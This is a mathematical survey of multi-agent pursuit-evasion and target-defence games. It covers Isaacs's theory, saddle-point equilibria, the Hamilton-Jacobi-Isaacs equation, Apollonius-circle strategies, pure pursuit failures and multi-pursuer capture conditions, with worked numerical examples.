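# Pursuit-evasion and target-defence games with many agents: equilibria, conditions for a successful defence, and the performance of simple strategies

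## The games and what counts as a solution

Pursuit-evasion games are mathematical models of a chase. Two sides move through the same space at the same time, one trying to catch the other, and each chooses its movements knowing that the other is doing the same. The simplest version has one pursuer and one evader. Other versions put a team on each side, and many also add a place to protect. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2023) review games with a place to protect in *Multiplayer reach-avoid differential games with simple motions*, and mention ground robots guarding a building, drones patrolling against poachers and boats shielding ferries.

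Suppose a straight border crosses a flat field. Five attackers start north of it and try to reach the south side, while five defenders try to catch them before they cross. Each player can move in any direction at up to its top speed and can change direction instantly, a model called simple motion. The position $x_i$ of player $i$ changes as $\dot{x}_i = v_i u_i$, where $v_i$ is the top speed and $u_i$ is a vector of length at most 1 that the player chooses at every moment. Vehicles with a turning circle need a different equation. The speed ratio α is the attacker's speed divided by the defender's, so the defender is faster when α is below 1. Yan and colleagues, among others, use the inverse.

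Capture can mean meeting an attacker exactly, called point capture, or coming within a fixed distance of it, called the capture radius. The definition can determine who wins. *Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) describes the classic game in which a lion chases a man in a closed disc and both have the same top speed. A lion that always runs straight at the man gets arbitrarily close to him but never reaches him, and in 1952 Besicovitch found a strategy that lets the man avoid point capture for ever. If the lion has any positive capture radius, it can catch the man by running straight at him.

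The definition of a game must also include what each player knows. In the standard version, every player sees all positions and knows all speeds, but does not know what the opponents will do next.

The border makes this a reach-avoid game, also called a target-defence game, rather than a pure pursuit-evasion game, in which only capture matters. On an open plane, a faster pursuer eventually catches its evader, but a faster defender can still arrive after the attacker has crossed the border. A defender can also win without catching anyone, by blocking the way forever, and an attacker may let a defender catch it so that a teammate gets through. Yan and colleagues point out that play can end in two ways, by capture or by entry, which complicates methods that work backwards from the end of the game, because they have to start from both.

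The theory comes from Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who joined the RAND Corporation in 1948. Breitner (2005), in *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions*, traces the basic ideas to an internal paper of November 1951, *Games of pursuit*. Four memoranda followed in 1954 and 1955, and Isaacs revised them into the first four chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965). One of them, his *Differential Games II* (1954), deals with how to define a differential game, which is a game in which differential equations govern the players' motion. In his best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, the driver of a fast car that cannot turn sharply tries to hit a slow pedestrian who can turn at once. Isaacs asked when the driver can force a collision and when the pedestrian can dodge for ever.

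Isaacs developed the theory by solving examples. In his preface, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he conceded that the lack of existence and uniqueness theorems might "seem a heresy to some". Much of the care that later authors take over definitions is meant to fill that gap.

### Who wins, and by how much

Isaacs distinguished two questions. The first, which he called a game of kind, is which side wins from a given starting position. For the field above, a starting position is a list of twenty numbers, two coordinates for each of ten players, called the state of the game. The defenders' winning region is the set of states from which they can force a win. The attackers have their own winning region, and the surface between the two is called the barrier. A twenty-dimensional region can't be drawn, so researchers usually fix the defenders' positions and map the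 places from which a single attacker could get through.

A game between teams needs a definition of winning. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) fixes a number $M$ in advance, and the attackers win if $M$ of them reach the target. With five attackers, the defenders must stop all five if $M = 1$, but only one if $M = 5$.

A game of degree asks how well each side does on a numerical payoff. Take an attacker that cannot cross the border in time. It may still want to get as near as possible before the defenders catch it, while they want to catch it far away. Let the payoff $J$ be its distance from the border at capture, which the defenders try to make large and the attacker tries to make small. A pair of team strategies $(D^*, A^*)$ is a saddle-point equilibrium if, for every other defender strategy $D$ and attacker strategy $A$,

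$$J(D, A^*) \le J(D^*, A^*) \le J(D^*, A).$$

The middle number is the value of the game. Defenders who play $D^*$ get at least this value whatever the attackers do, and attackers who play $A^*$ concede at most this value whatever the defenders do. Neither team has to predict the other, which is why *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) treats finding saddle-point strategies as the central problem of the field.

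The inequalities compare whole teams, so $D$ must do no better than $D^*$ even if it changes the movements of all five defenders at once. Requiring only that no single defender can gain by changing its own behaviour is a weaker condition, because two defenders might still both do better by swapping attackers.

### What a player knows when it chooses

A strategy also has to specify what a player may react to. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, compare four possibilities. An open-loop strategy fixes all of a player's movements at the start. A state-feedback strategy sets the player's heading according to the current positions. A non-anticipative strategy lets a player respond to the opponent's choices up to and including the present instant, but not to later ones. An anticipative strategy would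 let a player use the opponent's whole future path, so it is a poor model of most real contests.

Who wins can depend on whether the players fix their paths in advance or react to each other's positions. Suppose a wall has two gates. One defender stands on the line of the wall, midway between them, and an attacker of equal speed stands straight across from it. If the defender must fix its path in advance and the attacker learns the plan, the attacker goes through a gate the plan leaves unguarded. If the attacker must commit first, the defender goes to the gate the attacker has chosen and waits. So under open-loop play, whoever commits second wins. Under state feedback, the defender wins whatever the order, because it copies the attacker's sideways movement and so covers both gates.

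Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a game with four defenders, four attackers and some obstacles, where all players had the same top speed. According to their calculation, defenders who react to the players' positions throughout are guaranteed to keep every attacker from the target. They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which each defender first runs to a precomputed point on a path that shields the target and only then begins to react. From the same starting positions, this method guarantees that the defenders stop three of the four attackers.

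The difference between state feedback and non-anticipative play is smaller. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) defines an upper and a lower value, which differ in which side uses the non-anticipative strategy; the game has a value when the two are equal. Under simple motion, each player's heading affects only its own velocity, so knowing the opponent's current heading gives no advantage, and optimal play reduces to state feedback. A note by the CMU Intent Lab makes the same point for any game in which the two sides' controls enter the equations separately, and adds that otherwise the non-anticipative side has a small advantage. Mitchell and colleagues, who compute which states are unsafe, give that advantage to the hostile player so that any error is on the side of caution.

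A sensible-looking definition of a strategy can still allow both players to have a winning one. Bollobás and colleagues show this for non-anticipative strategies, using a lion and a man in a solid cylinder where a player can move at full speed horizontally and vertically at once. The lion starts directly above the man, copies his horizontal movements and descends, so it must catch him within one unit of time. The man watches the lion's very first instants of movement. If the lion has set off to the right at full speed, he runs left, and otherwise he runs right; once out from under the lion, he can evade it for ever. Each strategy beats every path the opponent could take, but no pair of paths obeys both rules. If the man runs right at full speed, the lion copies him, and his rule then requires him to run left; if he runs left, the lion again copies him, and his rule requires him to run right.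 Bollobás and colleagues expect the paradox to vanish if players take turns or react with a slight delay, and they conjecture that it cannot occur in ordinary Euclidean space when the game has a time limit.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Write $V(x)$ for the value of the game that starts in state $x$. If both sides play optimally, the predicted result should not change as play goes on, since the defenders' best effort to raise it exactly cancels the attackers' best effort to lower it. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation puts this balance into symbols. With $f$ for the list of all the players' velocities, $u_D$ and $u_A$ for the two teams' headings, and a payoff that depends only on where the game ends, it reads

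$$\min_{u_A}\,\max_{u_D}\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u_D,u_A) = 0,$$

together with the condition that $V$ equals the payoff wherever the game stops. Under simple motion each defender's best heading is the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, and each attacker's is the direction in which $V$ falls fastest. Putting these headings in gives

$$\sum_i v_{D_i}\,\|\nabla_{D_i} V\| \;-\; \sum_j v_{A_j}\,\|\nabla_{A_j} V\| = 0.$$

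The term $\|\nabla_{D_i} V\|$ measures how much the outcome improves for each metre that defender $i$ moves in its best direction. A defender too far away to affect the outcome has a gradient of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

This second equation depends on the players' positions only through the gradient of $V$, so optimal paths are straight. Call the left-hand side $H(\lambda)$, with $\lambda = \nabla V$. Since $H(\nabla V(x)) = 0$ at every $x$, its derivative with respect to $x$ is also zero, so the matrix of second derivatives of $V$ times $\partial H/\partial\lambda$ is zero. But $\partial H/\partial\lambda$ is the velocity $\dot{x}$ under optimal play, and the matrix times $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $\nabla V$ changes along the path. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and so is every player's heading. The game can then be analysed with geometry instead of calculus,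 by finding the points each player can reach first (its dominance region). In the simplest case, the boundary of this region is an Apollonius circle.

The argument requires $V$ to be twice differentiable and the ground to be open, since paths bend around obstacles. Where two plans are equally good for a player, $V$ has a kink and the best heading can jump. The paths are also straight only when both sides play optimally. If an attacker swerves, a defender using state feedback recomputes its heading, but a defender committed to the original line would lose its guarantee.

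Authors also use the HJI equation to check a formula for $V$ that they have guessed from geometry or in any other way. According to Yan and colleagues, the formula is the value if it has continuous first derivatives everywhere before the end of the game, satisfies the equation there and matches the payoff at the end. This version of the test fails when the formula has kinks, so mathematicians then use viscosity solutions, a weaker notion of solution that allows kinks but still picks out one function. *RA-PI-DeepONet* (2026) uses the form of the equation for reach-avoid games, a variational inequality that accounts for both the target and the region to avoid. The inequality's unique viscosity solution is the value, and the side that wants to reach the target wins exactly where $V$ is zero or negative, so finding $V$ also solves the game of kind.

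### How the problem grows with the teams

General-purpose programs solve the HJI equation numerically by storing $V$ at the points of a grid. One defender and one attacker in the plane have four position coordinates, so a grid with 50 points per axis has $50^4$, or about 6 million, points. Chen and colleagues solved a case of about this size, with 45 points per axis, in roughly half an hour on a laptop. A two-against-two game needs $50^8$, or about 39 trillion, points. The five-against-five game in the opening scene has 20 coordinates and needs about $10^{34}$ points. Symmetry helps very little. A border of unlimited length looks the same all along, which removes only one of the 20 coordinates.

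Faster computers do not change this much. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues described four or five dimensions as slow but feasible. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) still start from the same obstacle in *HJ-Gauss*, and they replace the grid with random samples so that memory grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. On two-player games their results differed from grid solutions by relative errors of 0.03 to 0.20. They also ran the method on a 45-dimensional pursuit game between rockets, for which no grid solution exists for comparison. The iteration converged, but they note that it generally converges to the solution of a substitute problem rather than to the true value.

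Brute-force computation can't fully solve games between teams of more than a few agents. Researchers instead look for special cases they can solve with geometry, split the game into smaller ones, or accept approximate solutions.

### Three kinds of claim

These approaches give results of different strength, though the word "optimal" is used for all of them. The strongest is a proved equilibrium, which requires both halves of the saddle-point inequality. Some defence must secure the value against every possible attack, and some attack must hold the defenders to that value against every possible defence. The proof covers only the speeds, region and starting positions that its assumptions allow.

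A guarantee for one side is only half of a solution. Chen and colleagues pair defenders with attackers they can beat one-on-one. If there are $m$ such pairs, with no player in more than one, the defenders can stop at least $m$ attackers however the attackers play. The remaining attackers may still be stopped because, as Yan and colleagues observe, two defenders may together stop an attacker that would beat either of them alone. Counting pairs leaves out this cooperation, so the true value of the team game may be better for the defenders than the guarantee.

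A success rate in simulation is a different sort of evidence, because it is an average over the starting positions and evader behaviour tested, and a cleverer evader could lower it. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), for example, reports how often two pursuers with a learned value function catch an evader in a square field with a round obstacle in the middle. All three have limited turning rates, and the evader can go up to twice as fast as the pursuers. A single crossing in simulation can still disprove a claim that a defence never fails. Simulation can also show which of two rules does better against the same opponents, and for large teams it is often the only evidence available.

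## One defender against one attacker

Take one attacker at $A$ and one defender at $D$ on open ground, with simple motion and point capture. Each player gets to a point $X$ soonest by running straight at it, so $X$ belongs to the attacker's dominance region, the points it can reach first, when

$$\|X-A\| < \alpha\,\|X-D\|.$$

At equal speeds (α = 1) these are the points nearer to the attacker than to the defender, which form a half-plane bounded by the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two players. With several equally fast defenders, the points nearer to the attacker than to any defender form a region with straight sides, the attacker's Voronoi cell.

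When the attacker is slower, squaring both sides and collecting terms gives the inside of a circle, the Apollonius circle. Its centre $C$ and radius $R$ are

$$C=\frac{A-\alpha^2 D}{1-\alpha^2},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha d}{1-\alpha^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the players. The centre lies beyond the attacker as seen from the defender, so the attacker has more room behind it than in front. The circle shrinks onto the attacker as α falls towards 0.

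The attacker can run straight to any point $Q$ of its region without being cut off. If the defender could reach some point on the way as early as the attacker, it could continue to $Q$ and, being faster, arrive first. But by definition, the attacker reaches $Q$ first.

### Isaacs's target-guarding game

In Isaacs's target-guarding game, a defender protects an area of the plane from an attacker. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) recounts that Isaacs found a geometric solution for players of equal speed, and *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (2021) credits him with suggesting the Apollonius circle for slower attackers. If the region the attacker can reach before the defender overlaps the target, the attacker runs to a point in the overlap and wins. Otherwise both players run to the point of that region nearest the target,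 where they arrive together and the defender catches the attacker.

Let the border be the x-axis, with the attacker above it. The nearest point of the circle is then its lowest point, straight below the centre, at height

$$y=\frac{y_A-\alpha^2 y_D-\alpha d}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If this is positive, the defender wins and the value of the game is $y$, the attacker's distance from the border at capture. If it is negative, the attacker gets across. The barrier consists of the positions where it is zero.

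If the defender is at (3, 0), on the border, and the attacker is at (0, 4), then $d=5$ and the formula becomes $(4-5\alpha)/(1-\alpha^2)$, which is zero at α = 0.8. At α = 0.75 it gives 0.25/0.4375, or about 0.57, and the lowest point of the circle is near (−3.86, 0.57). The defender must run 6.88 units to reach that point, and the attacker must run 5.16, three quarters as far. If the defender's speed is 1, capture occurs after 6.88 time units.

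For a defender on the border, the barrier is a pair of straight lines that rise from its position, each at an angle of arcsin α to the border. The defender can stop any attacker that starts above both lines. At α = 0.75 the left-hand line passes through (0, 3.40), so an attacker starting at (0, 3) would get across. As α approaches 1, the lines become vertical. At equal speeds, a lone defender on an infinitely long border can therefore stop only an attacker directly opposite it.

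Neither player gains by leaving this plan. The attacker's half of the argument is short: it can run to the lowest point and wait there, so no defence can make the payoff larger than $y$. The defender's half needs more care, because the attacker may swerve. Let the defender keep recomputing the circle and heading for its current lowest point. Write $V$ for the height of that point, $e$ for the unit vector pointing directly away from the border, and $r$ for the unit vector from the defender towards the attacker. Differentiating the formula gives

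$$\nabla_A V=\frac{e-\alpha r}{1-\alpha^2},\qquad \nabla_D V=\frac{\alpha\,(r-\alpha e)}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

The gradient of $V$ with respect to the defender's position points towards the lowest point of the circle, so the defender raises $V$ fastest by running there. Since $e$ and $r$ both have length 1, the vectors $e-\alpha r$ and $r-\alpha e$ have the same length, $N$. The defender, at speed 1, raises $V$ at the rate $\alpha N/(1-\alpha^2)$, and the attacker, at speed $\alpha$, can lower it no faster. So $V$ never falls, and the attacker, which is always inside the circle, never gets below the starting value of $V$. Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games*, check this with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation and then use the border formula as a building block for games between teams.

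### Why running straight at the attacker fails

Pure pursuit is the rule of always heading for the opponent's current position at full speed. The capture time has a simple formula when the attacker keeps to a straight course. Let $s$ be the current distance between the players, and θ the angle between the attacker's heading and the line from defender to attacker, so that θ = 0 means running directly away. Let $p=s\cos\theta$ be the attacker's lead measured along its own course. With the defender's speed set to 1,

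$$\dot{s}=\alpha\cos\theta-1,\qquad \dot{p}=\alpha-\cos\theta.$$

In the combination $s+\alpha p$ the cosines cancel, so it falls at the constant rate $1-\alpha^2$. It starts at $d(1+\alpha\cos\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the initial angle, and reaches zero at capture. Pure pursuit therefore takes

$$T=\frac{d\,(1+\alpha\cos\theta_0)}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

A defender can catch the attacker sooner if it knows the attacker's course and runs straight to the meeting point. *Basic Engagement Zones* (Von Moll and Weintraub, 2023) uses the fact that this collision course is the quickest way to intercept a player on a fixed heading. The meeting time is the expression for $T$ with $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2\sin^2\theta_0}$ in place of the 1 in the brackets. The two times are equal when the attacker runs directly towards or away from the defender, and differ most when it runs at right angles to the line between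 them.

An attacker heading for a border often runs nearly at right angles to the line between it and the defender. In the worked example at α = 0.75, the angle is about 95 degrees on the attacker's optimal path. If the attacker continues straight past the meeting point, it reaches the border at time 8.03, when a defender using pure pursuit is still about two thirds of a unit behind. The defender would catch it only at time 10.72, 1.34 units beyond the border.

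Comparing $T$ with the time to the border for every straight run from (0, 4) shows that some run gets past pure pursuit whenever α is above about 0.67, while the best defence holds up to 0.8. In *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Dorothy, Maity and colleagues (2021) point out more generally that an attacker facing pure pursuit can reach every point of its Apollonius circle and some points outside it. They trace the mistake to using a strategy meant for games about when capture happens in a game about where it happens.

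### Targets of other shapes

For any target on open ground, the defender can win when α is below the smallest value of $\|X-A\|/\|X-D\|$ among the target's points $X$. Dorothy and colleagues call this value the critical speed, and it is the speed ratio at which the circle first touches the target. In the worked example it is 0.8, at the border point (−5.33, 0). If a wall closed the border west of $x=-2$, the attacker would have to head for the end of the wall, and the critical speed would rise to 0.89. Yan and colleagues give the barrier for a border with two ends. The middle of the barrier is part of a hyperbola, which becomes the pair of lines above when the defender stands on the border. Towards each side, the barrier is an arc of a circle centred on that end of the border, because an attacker that starts far to one side runs for that end.

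If the target is convex, meaning a single piece with no dents, only one point of the attacker's circle is nearest to it, so the rule of running to that point is unambiguous. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* uses the HJI equation to verify that this rule gives a saddle point. If the target is in several pieces, two points of the circle may be equally near, and a defender following the rule can lose a game it should win.

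Dorothy and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two vertical target lines, one on each side of the players. The defender starts below the attacker and always heads for whichever side of the circle is closer to a target. If the attacker runs straight up the middle, the closer side keeps changing and the defender zigzags. Its two headings are each at an angle of $\arctan\alpha$ to the vertical, so it climbs at only $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, while the attacker climbs at $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.786, the attacker pulls away. The circle grows with the distance between the players until it touches a target, and the attacker wins.

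A defender that can observe the attacker's current heading can run to the point where a line along that heading meets the current circle. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves this strategy correct. If the attacker in the worked example runs straight down instead of towards (−3.86, 0.57), the defender catches it 1.49 units above the border.

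Their proof compares the directions to two points on the circle, the one that both players are running to and any other. The angle between these directions is never larger for the defender than for the attacker, so the defender moves at least as directly towards the other point, and its remaining running time to that point falls at least as fast. The attacker therefore never becomes able to reach a point outside its original circle before the defender does. The distance between the players also shrinks at least as fast as the difference in their speeds, so in the worked example the defender captures the attacker within 20 time units, however the attacker runs.

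Dorothy and colleagues found a rule that needs only the players' positions. Let $C_0$ and $R_0$ be the centre and radius of the circle at the start, and $C$ and $R$ those of the current one. Choose a small margin δ. With $r$ again the unit vector towards the attacker, the defender runs in the direction

$$(R_0+\delta-R)\,r+\alpha\,(C-C_0).$$

At the start the second term is zero, so the rule is pure pursuit. When the circle drifts to one side, the second term turns the defender that way. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) describes the first term as closing the distance and the second as keeping the target guarded. The proof uses the quantity $(R_0+\delta-R)^2-\|C-C_0\|^2$, which starts at $\delta^2$ and never falls. It therefore stays positive, which keeps the current circle inside the original one enlarged by δ.

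The defender can make the margin as small as it likes, so this one rule protects a target of any shape that the original circle does not touch. The heading also changes continuously, so there is no zigzag for the attacker to exploit. The rule limits where capture happens much more tightly than when. In the worked example, a margin of half the gap to the border guarantees capture within 0.005 units of the original circle, but only within 142 time units. Dorothy and colleagues call their time bound conservative and include it to show that the attacker cannot delay capture indefinitely.

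A defender who is uncertain of the attacker's top speed can use the rule by playing as if α were just below the critical value. If the attacker is slower than that, the guarantee still holds, and if it is faster than the critical value, no defence would have worked. A more exact estimate of the speed would help only if the players were competing over how far from the target the capture happens.

The attacker's current heading still matters when the circle just touches two separate targets. Huang and colleagues show that a defender who doesn't know the heading cannot guarantee a successful defence in this case, because the attacker can head towards one point of contact and then switch to the other.

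### Capture radius and obstacles

With a capture radius of ℓ, the defender threatens a point $X$ as soon as it is ℓ away from it. The attacker's region shrinks to the points where

$$\|X-A\|<\alpha\,(\|X-D\|-\ell).$$

The boundary is now a convex, egg-shaped curve called a Cartesian oval. In the worked example, a capture radius of 0.5 raises the critical speed ratio from 0.80 to 0.85. The reply proposed by Huang and colleagues still works, with the oval in place of the circle, but Dorothy and colleagues prove their rule only for point capture. The short border formula no longer applies in general, but finding the point of the region nearest the target is still a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve quickly. *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (2019) shows that, for a flat border in three dimensions, the solution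 satisfies the HJI equation.

At equal speeds the oval becomes one branch of a hyperbola, made up of the points that are closer to the attacker than to the defender by exactly ℓ. *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target* (2026) uses the same condition in a game where the target moves away from the attacker. Under optimal play, both attacker and defender head for a point that satisfies this condition.

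When there are obstacles, the defender may be unable to keep the attacker inside the attacker's region. This region can still be defined, using the shortest path around the obstacles instead of the straight-line distance, and the attacker can still reach every point in it. Huang and colleagues give an example with a thin wedge whose tip is at the origin and which widens to the right. The defender starts above it at (4, 5) and the attacker below it at (2, −1), with α = 2/3. To reach different points on the far side of the wedge, the attacker first runs to the tip and only then turns. The defender would have to set off in a different direction to intercept it at each point, but before the attacker turns, the defender cannot tell from its movements which point it will choose.

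The angle comparison that protects the defender on open ground fails here because the attacker's initial directions are the same while the defender's differ. So with obstacles, a region that stays clear of the target is necessary for a successful defence but not sufficient. In the example, the attacker reaches the tip well before the defender. Huang and colleagues prove that a single corner does not cause this problem if the defender can reach it first.

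## Several pursuers chasing one evader

When there is no target to protect, a single faster pursuer on open ground always catches the evader eventually, and additional pursuers only shorten the chase. When the pursuers are no faster than the evader, it may take a group to force a capture. Below, the pursuers move at speed 1 and the evader at speed α.

### Equal speeds on open ground

When all players are equally fast, the pursuers can force point capture if and only if the evader starts strictly inside their convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around their positions would enclose. This is called Pshenichnyi's condition. Forcing capture in the plane takes at least three pursuers, because the hull of two is a line segment, which has no interior.

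Bopardikar and Suri (2011), in *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas*, give a short proof that an evader anywhere else escapes. Some straight line through the evader's position has no pursuers on one side. The evader runs to that side, at right angles to the line, and no pursuer can gain on it in that direction. A pursuer that starts on the line can keep level only by running parallel to the evader, so the gap between them stays the same.

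Against an evader inside the hull, the pursuers can use parallel pursuit. Each pursuer keeps its compass direction from the evader fixed and uses whatever speed it has left to close in. Let $u$ be the evader's velocity and $n_i$ the unit vector from the evader to pursuer $i$. The pursuer's velocity is $u-\lambda_i n_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the distance shrinks. If the evader runs at full speed, the largest rate the pursuer can manage is

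$$\lambda_i = 2\max(0,\;u\cdot n_i).$$

A pursuer gains on the evader when the evader runs partly towards it, and otherwise copies the evader's movement and holds its distance. Because the directions from the evader to the pursuers never change, the evader stays inside the hull, where every heading takes it partly towards someone. Let $c$ be the minimum, over all evader headings $u$, of the largest product $u\cdot n_i$, where $n_i$ is the direction from the evader to pursuer $i$. The sum of the distances falls at a rate of at least $2c$ or 1, whichever is smaller, so capture takes at most the initial sum divided by that rate. For three pursuers evenly spaced around the evader at a distance of 10 units, $c=1/2$ and the limit is 30 time units. If the evader is close to the edge of the hull, $c$ is nearly zero and the chase can last a very long time.

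Bopardikar and Suri prove a version of this for players who take turns, with an evader that destroys any group of fewer than $k$ pursuers that reaches it. Capture is then possible exactly when the evader is strictly inside the $k$-hull, the set of points for which every line through the point has at least $k$ pursuers on each side. For $k=2$ this requires at least five pursuers in the plane. Closing in as fast as possible no longer works, because the pursuers would arrive one at a time. The nearest ones have to keep their distance until enough others are equally close.

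Parallel pursuit requires the pursuers to know the evader's current heading. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Surve and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can keep the evader enclosed using positions alone. The pursuers can move as they like until the evader reaches an edge of the hull. The two pursuers at the ends of that edge then turn outwards, each by an angle φ from the line towards the evader. Both ends of the edge, and the point on it where the evader stands, then move outwards at speed $\sin\varphi$, so the evader cannot cross if $\sin\varphi\ge\alpha$.

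At equal speeds this leaves only φ = 90 degrees. The two pursuers run straight outwards and get no closer to the evader, which stays enclosed but may never be caught. Against a slower evader, they can also close in. At α = 0.6, φ can be as small as 37 degrees, and each pursuer then moves along the edge towards the evader at 0.8 of its full speed. Patra and colleagues prove that strategies of this kind capture any strictly slower evader in finite time, given a positive capture radius. A lone pursuer could catch the same evader, but perhaps far away, whereas here the evader never leaves the ring.

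A capture radius also changes how many pursuers a capture takes. According to *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024), two pursuers with capture radius ℓ beat an equally fast evader exactly when it starts inside the convex hull of their two capture disks. Put the pursuers at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with ℓ = 1, and let the evader start at $(0,h)$ and run straight up. The earliest time at which they can come within ℓ of it is

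$$T=\frac{99+h^2}{2(1-h)}.$$

This is 49.5 for $h=0$ and 499 for $h=0.9$, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches 1. Under point capture, the same two pursuers would never catch the evader from any of these positions.

Larger groups of pursuers can reduce the game to this one. Once every two pursuers are within $\sqrt3\,\ell$ of each other, their capture disks cover their whole convex hull. By then, an evader that started inside the hull must have either entered a capture disk or reached an edge of the hull, where the two pursuers at the ends of that edge can capture it.

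### The lion and the man

In the lion-and-man game the man cannot keep running in a straight line, because the disc has an edge. Besicovitch's man avoids an equally fast lion forever by repeating the sideways escape above in ever shorter steps. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the man starts at the centre. In each step he runs at right angles to the line through the centre and his position at the start of the step (for the first step, the line through the centre and the lion), on the side away from the lion. This way the lion can't catch him during the step.

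By Pythagoras, each step adds the square of its length to the square of the evader's distance from the centre. With steps of length 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the squares add up to about 0.645, so the evader never gets farther than about 0.80 from the centre. The lengths add up to infinity, so the evader can follow this plan forever.

This result is reversed if the capture radius is positive or the players take turns. Bopardikar and Suri recount that David Gale conjectured, and Jiří Sgall proved, that a lion alternating moves of limited length with the man reaches his exact position after finitely many moves. The lion first picks the point $C$ on the boundary directly behind it, as seen from the man. After each of the man's moves, it goes to the point nearest him that it can reach on the line between $C$ and his new position. In a convex region of diameter $D$, measured in move lengths, the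 number of moves grows at most in proportion to $D^2$. Bopardikar and Suri compare capture by turns to coming within a small distance in continuous time, so we can infer little about point capture in continuous time from a theorem about players who take turns.

### Shrinking the evader's cell

In a bounded region, pursuers can try to shrink the area the evader can reach before any of them, instead of chasing the evader directly. If all players are equally fast, this area is the evader's Voronoi cell. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2011) use this approach in *Guaranteed Decentralized Pursuit-Evasion in the Plane with Multiple Pursuers*. Each pursuer whose cell borders the evader's cell moves to shrink that cell as fast as possible, while the others head straight for the evader.

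The best direction for a pursuer is towards the midpoint of the edge that its cell shares with the evader's cell. Let $s$ be the distance between the two players, $L$ the length of the edge, and $m$ the distance from the edge's midpoint to the line joining the players. If the pursuer moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ towards the evader, the edge advances by $\varepsilon/2$ and the evader's cell loses an area of $L\varepsilon/2$. If the pursuer instead moves $\varepsilon$ sideways, towards the side where the midpoint lies, the edge tilts and the evader's cell loses $Lm\varepsilon/s$. The best direction therefore combines forward and sideways movement in the ratio $s/2$ to $m$, which points at the midpoint because the edge is $s/2$ away from the pursuer.

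With one pursuer, the evader can stop its cell from shrinking only by running at full speed to the same midpoint, which reduces the distance between the players. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also show that the evader cannot escape by switching between protecting its area and protecting its distance, because at least one of the two is always falling at or above a certain minimum rate. The area cannot fall for ever, so the pursuer captures the evader in finite time, however the evader moves.

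The theorem assumes a convex polygon, equal top speeds and a positive capture radius. It could not hold for point capture, because Besicovitch's man would escape a single pursuer. The proof needs only one pursuer, so the guarantee for groups doesn't show how much cooperation helps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues explore cooperation through simulations in a 10-by-10 square, with a capture radius of 0.25 and a person steering the evader. In one run, three pursuers that started in a tight bunch spread out around the evader and captured it after 10.26 time units. This shows that the rule can produce cooperative behaviour, but they do not compare it with another rule from the same start.

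Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Safe-Reachable Area Cooperative Pursuit*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues move from convex polygons to bounded regions without holes. *Intercepting Rogue Robots* gives a method that guarantees the capture of several evaders in convex regions, with a version for three dimensions.

An evader can circle a hole in a polygon, so *Capturing an Evader in Polygonal Environments* (2011) uses a different method for polygons with holes. Two pursuers guard paths that close off the part of the polygon containing the evader, who can't cross either path without being caught. The third pursuer guards a path that divides this part in two, or drives the evader out of a piece without holes. Either way, the evader's region shrinks and one pursuer becomes free to repeat the step. Three pursuers are enough to catch the evader in any polygon with holes, as they are on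 any planar graph.

Even when capture is guaranteed, there remains the question of how long the evader can avoid it. *Cooperative versus decentralized strategies in three-pursuer single-evader games* (2020) derives the capture time for one decentralised rule by constructing the evader's best reply. The construction relies on the evader being able to safely reach any point inside its Voronoi cell. The capture time is exact for that rule, but another pursuit strategy might be faster.

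### Faster pursuers

Hugo Steinhaus posed a two-pursuer problem in 1925 that Isaacs later solved as the game of two cutters and a fugitive ship. In this game, two faster boats try to catch a slower one as soon as possible. The evader's safe region, the points it can reach before either pursuer, is the overlap of two Apollonius discs, one for each pursuer.

Pachter, Von Moll and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperative Pursuit by Multiple Pursuers of a Single Evader*, extend this geometry to larger groups of equally fast pursuers. They find that, coincidences of position aside, one, two or three critical pursuers make the capture, however large the group. The evader's options explain why. It can run straight to any point $X$ of its safe region $S$ and wait there until the first pursuer arrives. Whatever the pursuers do, it can therefore survive for at least

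$$T=\max_{X\in S}\;\min_i\;\|X-P_i\|,$$

where $P_i$ is the starting position of pursuer $i$. The best $X$ is the point of the safe region farthest from its nearest pursuer.

In a chase, this point is the far end of one pursuer's Apollonius circle. The evader runs directly away from that pursuer, which follows and captures it without help. At α = 0.5, a pursuer that starts 10 units away takes 20 time units. The other pursuers don't affect the outcome if the far end of the circle lies inside all their Apollonius discs, because none of them can reach it before the evader.

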